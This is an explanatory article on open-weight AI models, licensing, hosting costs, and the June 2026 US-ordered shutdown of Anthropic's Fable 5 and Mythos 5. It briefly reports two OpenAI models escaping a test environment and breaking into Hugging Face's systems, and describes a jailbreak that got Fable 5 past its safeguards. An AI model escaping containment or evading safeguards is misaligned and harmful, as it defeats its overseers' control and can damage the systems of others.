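# Open-weight AI models and dependence on closed-model providers

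## What open-weight models are and how people run them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Most of the strongest AI models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters on their own computers, or on those of hosts they choose, and charge for each request. A ministry, hospital or software company that builds on a closed model relies on one firm to keep selling access, at prices and on terms that the firm sets. Open-weight models remove part of that reliance, but somebody must still pay for the computers and train the next model, and criminals can download the files too.

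### What a developer releases

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. They do nothing on their own. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, defines a model as consisting of an architecture (the layout of the calculations), the weights, and the code for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A language model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and a big enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer.

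Model weights contain no readable record of the data and procedure that produced them, and open-source AI differs from open-weight AI in supplying that record. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To meet the definition, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself because, according to its FAQ, training data matters for studying a system but practitioners do not necessarily use it when they modify a trained model.

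Hardly any models meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Companies and newspapers that call a model "open source" usually mean that people can download the weights.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places AI models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through particular applications. Anthropic sold access to Claude 4 through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, that is, train it further for a task of their own. Downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, are more open than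 these. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, is more open still, with weights, data and code all public but with restrictions on use.

Open-weight models also come with different licences. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, let people use, change, redistribute and sell a model with few conditions. Other developers write their own terms. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, says that the Chinese company Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a licence that restricts commercial use. The essay adds that courts have not settled whether copyright applies to weights at all. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright may not bind anyone. Even if a licence is binding, the developer can enforce it only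 through legal action and cannot use it to switch off a model that a company already has on its servers.

### Four ways to use a model

People can use open-weight models without downloading them, and most users of the largest ones probably do. A customer can buy access to a model from its developer or from a third-party host. The host of a closed model is typically a cloud company with a contract to sell access, as Amazon has for Anthropic's Claude. Any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, with no agreement needed beyond the licence. The customer can also download open weights and run the model on hardware it owns or controls, which is called local deployment.

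| Way of using the model | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who sets the price | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer; customers only as far as it offers fine-tuning | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host, closed model | The host, and the developer if their contract allows it | The developer | The host, within its deal with the developer | The host or the developer |
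| Third-party host, open weights | The host | The host, or a customer with its own copy | The host, in competition with others | The host, but the customer can take the same weights elsewhere |
| Local deployment | The user | The user | No price per token; the user pays for machines, power and staff | Nobody from outside |

The second column shows who is technically able to read the data, though contracts and privacy law often forbid them to do so. The last column leaves out governments, which can give orders to any company in their jurisdiction.

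Hosting open-weight models has become a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Many hosts now offer a popular model as soon as it is released. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) named six hosts on the day of release, plus OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers one interface to many models and hosts. The announcement also described running the 816-billion-parameter model locally on two desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory. Smaller models need much less hardware. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer runs on a PC with a single consumer graphics card.

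A model can also move from one row of the table to another. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, its customers were in the same position as customers of a closed model. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all.

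### Why nobody can take a release back

Once weights are public, no one can recall all the copies. Hugging Face and GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will still find a copy that somebody saved or reposted. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of these things to copies that run on other people's machines.

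Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds a flaw in a closed model, it can fix the model in one place and every customer gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but products built on the old one keep the flaw until their makers switch to the new one, and some users do not want the correction. Safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, are much easier to remove from a downloaded model, because the user can retrain the model to ignore them or delete the filtering code.

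Customers value open weights for much the same reasons. Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, it cannot cut off a clinic that runs a copy. It also cannot see the patients' records or change the model's behaviour halfway through a trial. Users can retrain the model, which allows them to strip out safeguards but also to adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking, all uses that Bengio and colleagues mention. Outside researchers can test the model directly and find faults the developer missed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a rescue drone carrying its own model avoids the delay of tens of milliseconds, or the loss of connection, that can come with using a distant data centre.

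Nobody can measure the use of open models well. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source covers all of it, so analysts rely on download counts and on the traffic of services such as OpenRouter. Estimates differ widely. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026, by tokens, had open weights. Yet the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), citing an earlier edition of Mozilla's report, gives open models only 20% of usage by tokens. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, so they are a poor guide to other users, and neither figure can include models that companies run privately on their own hardware.

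### Five parts of dependence

Dependence is how much a user would lose if a supplier withdrew access, raised prices, changed its terms or stopped releasing new models. Open weights reduce some kinds of dependence much more than others, so it helps to consider access, price, terms and behaviour, data exposure, and the supply of new models separately.

Open-weight models help users most by protecting their access to a model. A local copy keeps working whatever its developer decides, and during cloud outages. Customers of a third-party host have weaker protection, because the host can fail or drop the model, but they can look for another host with the same weights. Users of closed models can switch only to a different model, which may need new testing and instructions.

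Competition between hosts also keeps prices down, though not below the cost of running the model. DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August 2026, making output 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive. Mozilla records this as the first list-price rise for an open model. Where weights are public, customers can respond to such a rise by switching to a cheaper host or running the model on their own machines, which also costs money. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, high infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%.

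An incident in July 2026 shows the risk of depending on a supplier's terms and a model's behaviour. According to Brookings, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version that Nvidia had quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight, to save memory). This is a single case, and the lack of a block would have helped an attacker just as much. Users who have the weights are also still affected by the developer's choices. The Open Source Initiative argues that when a developer releases weights without either data or code, its decisions become the defaults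 for users. Users can change those defaults by fine-tuning, but only if they notice them.

Who receives a user's data depends on where the model runs and very little on who made it. A company that uses DeepSeek's API sends its text to DeepSeek, but if it runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, it doesn't have to send its text to anyone. If it uses a third-party host, that host receives the text. Amazon (2026) says one reason it released Ergo, an open-weight model, is that customers want to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data.

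Open weights help least with the supply of new models. Downloading a model gives users one version and no right to the next, which developers still have to fund. The Open Source Initiative, again citing Mozilla, reports that open models account for 20% of usage but 4% of revenue. RedMonk sees open weights as a tactic for reaching other goals: Nvidia wants to sell chips, Alibaba wants cloud customers, and the Chinese state subsidises developers for strategic reasons. Any of these motives could fade. Policies on releasing weights have repeatedly changed in both directions. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away", but Amazon gave Ergo away a year later.

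### From GPT-2 to Muse Spark: a short history

Researchers shared model weights long before anyone sold access to them. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 it withheld those of GPT-2, citing the risk of spam and offensive text, among other reasons, but released them nine months later. It never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model, and sold access to it instead.

Meta became the main Western supplier of open weights. It gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies soon circulated online without its permission. Most businesses could use later versions under Meta's own licence. Many developers built on them, including, at first, quite a few Chinese laboratories.

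That direction of borrowing changed with DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). R1 performed comparably to o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on a number of benchmarks. It came under the MIT licence, whereas the licence for V3, DeepSeek's model of the month before, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. The prospect of cheap, capable models alarmed investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock-market history. Meinhardt and colleagues write that R1 appealed to users because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes.

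Cloutier and colleagues are harsher, writing that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, since so little open-model use can be observed, but R1's clearest effect was on other developers. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent Chinese defender of closed models, released weights in June 2025. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By September, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

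Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model of its Llama 4 generation, and in spring 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model that it described as unsuitable for open release. But in August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark (trained on its outputs), under Apache 2.0. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which allows "many developers", but not all, to use the model for free. Meta stopped releasing weights and partly resumed within about half a year, and companies that had built on Llama had no say in either decision.

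### Where open models stood in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the current gap by taking an open model's score on a combined index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grew by the 29 days that had passed since then, because downloaded weights don't change while closed models keep improving. The gap at release has not shrunk steadily over time, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and R1 was 130.

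A lag measured in days is also an average across very different kinds of work. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. Amazon had no motive to favour a closed rival, and it kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data. An organisation that chose open weights would lose little on short programming jobs but, for now, a great deal on very long tasks.

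## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer three days after releasing them, because the US government had barred foreigners from using them. Fable 5, the one on general sale, was unavailable for almost three weeks. Many politicians and analysts were only partly right to conclude that governments and companies should move to open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and by most accounts the open-weight models of the time were no better than those.

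### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards, and anyone could buy access. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as the think tank CEPA notes.

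At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, called the order a misunderstanding and apologised for the disruption.

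The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had no firm date for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government.

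### Why Americans and cloud customers lost access too

The order did not apply to American citizens, but Anthropic could not separate them from everybody else. Lutnick had defined the restriction by nationality, not location, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Boston counted as foreign, and so did some of Anthropic's researchers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal term covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The list of 26 June made partial access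 practical, because Anthropic then had to check only which organisation a user worked for.

Amazon's cloud business sold Fable 5 through a service that Anthropic operated and through Bedrock, which AWS (2026) told customers keeps their data within Amazon's own infrastructure. Channy (2026) announced on launch day that Bedrock offered the model from Stockholm. That Friday night, Amazon posted a notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Companies using Fable 5 in Stockholm could decide where their data went but could not keep the model running. Customers of Google's and Microsoft's clouds also lost Fable 5. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

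### The weakness behind the order

The government acted on a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, had found one that made Fable 5 identify software flaws. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to hold the models back, and that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and had given no details.

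Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. In its tests, several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and it concluded that the method unlocked none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. If that is right, foreigners could already download a model with the abilities exposed by the reported weakness, so the order did not keep those abilities from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. It also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so the government had some reason for its general worry. The two sides disagreed about how much of that ability the jailbreak had exposed, and Lutnick offered no technical evidence in the letter.

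Anthropic restored customers' access to the model with a newly trained filter that stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

### An untested legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* finds nothing new in the instrument but calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

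The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This second ground does not clearly justify barring users such as a Canadian hospital.

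It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau treated remote use of software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

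The government can argue that access to Fable 5 might amount to a partial release of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this weak, because the export rules do not count sharing a compiled program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the government's authority plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That would better support controlling dangerous answers than banning all foreign use.

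No court has ruled on the shutdown. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but its lawyers at Spencer Fane say it dropped the case once access returned. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick asking for his evidence and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, said the Commerce Department's letter had needed no review by other departments. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Customers of any American developer have to assume that the bureau could use those tools again.

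### Who lost what

Most customers lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, few companies had built anything on it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites spending data from the finance company Ramp showing that even in July, after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. Some individuals felt the loss much more. One researcher said in Ynet's *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* that a day and a half with the model had moved her work forward considerably, and that colleagues had made progress on problems that had held them up for years.

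Security teams had the strongest complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told the outlet that companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers could make full use of comparable AI, and that the halt shortened the time they had to do so. More than a hundred executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. It is hard to judge how much security teams lost, because Anthropic said all its other models stayed available. Read literally, that includes Mythos Preview, the earlier version Glasswing members already had.

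Allied governments learned that access agreed with Anthropic still depended on Washington's consent. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Glasswing. The European Union negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). American agencies were also without Mythos 5 until 26 June, although the order was not aimed at them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a memorandum the administration had issued a week earlier, which insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which US national security staff depend.

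### Reactions in Europe, Britain and Canada

European politicians mostly treated the shutdown as proof of a danger they had warned about for years. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected these and other responses. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore. The European Commission had published a plan for technological sovereignty nine days before the order.

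In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building AI capacity. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence.

MacKenzie noted in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model* that Canadians were in the same position as everyone else, despite Canada's close security ties with the United States. Canada was already among the countries trying to rely less on American technology. Before the shutdown, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had argued that sovereignty over AI was a matter of democracy and of preventing any one country from dominating the others.

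In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Christakis objects to talk of a "kill switch" and argues that the US did not set out to cut off Europe or any other ally. The events support this, since Americans lost access to the models too. But a foreign hospital's dependence is the same whether the US government means to harm it or doesn't consider it.

### Whether open weights would have helped

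Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the order and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that buyers cannot know whether the US government will cut off future closed models, which he called "a big advantage to open models".

Anyone with downloaded weights on their own machines would have kept a working model, without a nationality check or a licence. Reddie writes that published weights have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them after release. But if remote access to a model counts as an export, Commerce could send the same kind of letter to an American company that hosts open weights, and its foreign customers would have to move to a host abroad.

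Users of open-weight models would not have had anything as good as Fable 5. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models from February and March. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, rated GLM-5.2 "just a tick below Opus 4.8". Opus 4.8 was still on sale, so a company that moved to an open-weight model on 13 June would have chosen one that was roughly as good as an available closed model or slightly worse. It might have saved money, since V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, but that was also true before the order.

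Open weights would have mattered far more if Lutnick had barred foreigners from every Anthropic model, or from every American one. A ministry or a hospital could reasonably keep them as insurance against that kind of order. It would still need computers to run them on, and Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

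There is little evidence that customers switched because of the shutdown. The strongest is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that tracked traffic on the gateway OpenRouter. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of 9 June to 17.6% in the week of 23 June, while GLM-5.2 rose from zero to 6.7%, and the post concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Its own figures make that doubtful. The Chinese developer MiniMax, which was not shut down, lost 4.3 points over the same period, compared with Anthropic's 3.1. The week of 9 June also included the launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic's share in the week of 23 June was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch. A cheap new model that drew users from all providers would produce much the same pattern.

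In Ramp's index, however, Anthropic gained more business customers than any other developer in July, reaching 43.5% of businesses, while the share paying for services that host open models grew slowly, as it had since January. Some governments looked for another closed supplier instead. In mid-June Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, but on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

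The shutdown may still have a slower effect that a few weeks of traffic data would not show. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls led buyers to accept inferior substitutes and other countries to develop their own technology in fields including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

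## Kimi K3: what it costs to run a very large open model

An organisation that keeps open weights in case of another shutdown needs computers that can run them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced about five weeks after the order against Fable 5, needs at least twenty data-centre chips, and Moonshot recommends 64. K3 was the strongest open-weight model when its weights were released, and it scored close to the best closed models in independent tests. But it cost nearly as much per task as one of those models, and few organisations could run it more cheaply than a hosting provider could.

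### The release

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and began selling API access the same day. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that they appeared on Hugging Face that day. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the nearest open competitor, and 1 trillion for Moonshot's K2 (The Next Web, *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*).

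Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work.

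The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) largely confirmed Moonshot's account in its own tests. K3 scored 57 on its Intelligence Index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and well ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.2 (51) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (44). It ranked first on an office automation benchmark and second to Fable 5 on long knowledge-work tasks. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance, rose from 39% to 51%. In a follow-up, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on each knowledge-work task.

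Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The output price was less than a third of Fable 5's $50, but almost four times the $4 that Moonshot had charged for K2.6. Some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job, so Artificial Analysis also worked out the average cost of a task in its index. K3 cost $0.94, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Opus 4.8 $1.80, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3 would have saved about a tenth of the cost per task and got a slightly weaker model.

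Even the cheap open models are not always more cost-efficient than small closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

K3 came with a stricter licence than Moonshot's earlier models. The K2 licence only required very large commercial products to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new clause for any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business or has an affiliate that does. If the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The clause applies to every big cloud company and probably most established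 hosts, but not to a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff. For large hosts, K3 is closer to a closed model than to one under the MIT licence, because Moonshot can choose whom it deals with.

### How much memory the weights need

Large models run on accelerators, chips built for the calculations that neural networks require. Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights with 4 bits each, and it trained the model to work at that precision, so users do not have to shrink it afterwards and risk losing quality. The minimum follows from simple arithmetic:

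2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 17.5, so 18 accelerators

The actual download is a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, and needs 20 accelerators. It is larger because Moonshot left some parts at higher precision, including the attention layers and the image-processing component, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, the whole model would be 5.6 terabytes and need 70 accelerators.

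Twenty chips would hold the weights but leave almost no room for anything else. A running model also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is three servers with 24 chips. Newer chips hold more, and eight of Nvidia's B300s have about two terabytes of memory in total. The copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card in Dell's Hugging Face catalogue lists a B300 server as compatible.

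Other open-weight models need far less hardware. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion parameters, which take up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on one H100. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B needs 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can run it, though more slowly than a data centre would, and the quantisation may reduce its quality somewhat.

Small models can nearly match much larger ones on easier tests and still fall well behind on harder ones. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times its size. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, a 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, had found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best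 models of a year or less before. But the August index was too easy in places to show the benefit of the extra parameters. Artificial Analysis has since moved to harder tests, on which Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20, GLM-5.3 scores 32 and K3's successor scores 46.

### Why K3 uses only a small part of itself at a time

K3 does much less computation than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so nearly every layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that selects which to use. For each token, the router selects 16 of 896 experts, and two others process every token. In total, 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the model, are active for each token. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used all 2.8 trillion parameters.

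Using only some of the experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory needed. The next token may go to different experts, and a server handling hundreds of users at once needs most of the experts. Fetching them from disk as needed would be far too slow for ordinary use, so all 896 have to stay loaded. Qwen 3.8 27B, by contrast, uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. It therefore does more computation per token than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which activates 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters, but DeepSeek's model needs twenty times as much memory.

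Mixture-of-experts models suit large shared installations. The chip has to read an expert's weights from memory whether it uses them for one token or a hundred, so the cost per token falls as more people use the machine at once. For efficiency, Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them. A hospital with a few dozen users would pay for the same memory and leave most of the capacity idle.

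### When self-hosting is cheaper

The cost of self-hosting depends on how much work the machines do:

cost per million tokens = hourly server cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of time in use)

The hourly cost is nearly fixed, because an idle server costs about as much as a busy one. All Things How, a how-to website, estimates that renting four H100s costs $8,000 to $12,000 a month. It gives that figure for running Kimi K2.6, whose weights would not fit on four H100s, but the price per chip is still usable. At the midpoint of $2,500 per chip per month, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost $160,000 a month, or about $219 an hour.

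When K3's weights came out, most hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer who sends three input tokens for every output token therefore pays an average of $6 per million tokens. The 64 chips needed for self-hosting cost $219 an hour, so self-hosting breaks even at 36.5 million tokens an hour, averaged over day and night. This is about 27 billion tokens a month, or 10,000 a second.

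Few organisations have that much work to do, especially at night. If staff use the model for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, it is in use 24% of the time, and the servers must process about 43,000 tokens a second during those hours to reach the same average. Prompt length, chip type and software determine whether they can. The results vary so much that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, keeps a live benchmark of how many K3 tokens a dollar buys on each configuration.

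Renting 64 chips can save money only if a customer spends more than about $160,000 a month with a host. An organisation could use 24 chips for $60,000 a month and break even at 10 billion tokens, but the smaller system would have little working memory and could serve fewer people at once. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers who keep the system running.

Discounts and price cuts raise the break-even volume. Moonshot charged only $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, which is text its servers had recently processed and stored, and said that more than 90% of input in programming work qualified. At 90%, the average price in the example falls from $6 to about $4.20, and the break-even volume on 64 chips rises to 38 billion tokens a month. A self-hoster could also save some computation by caching, however. Three months later, Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro, the successor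 to K3. An organisation that had signed a long server lease in July would not have benefited from that cut.

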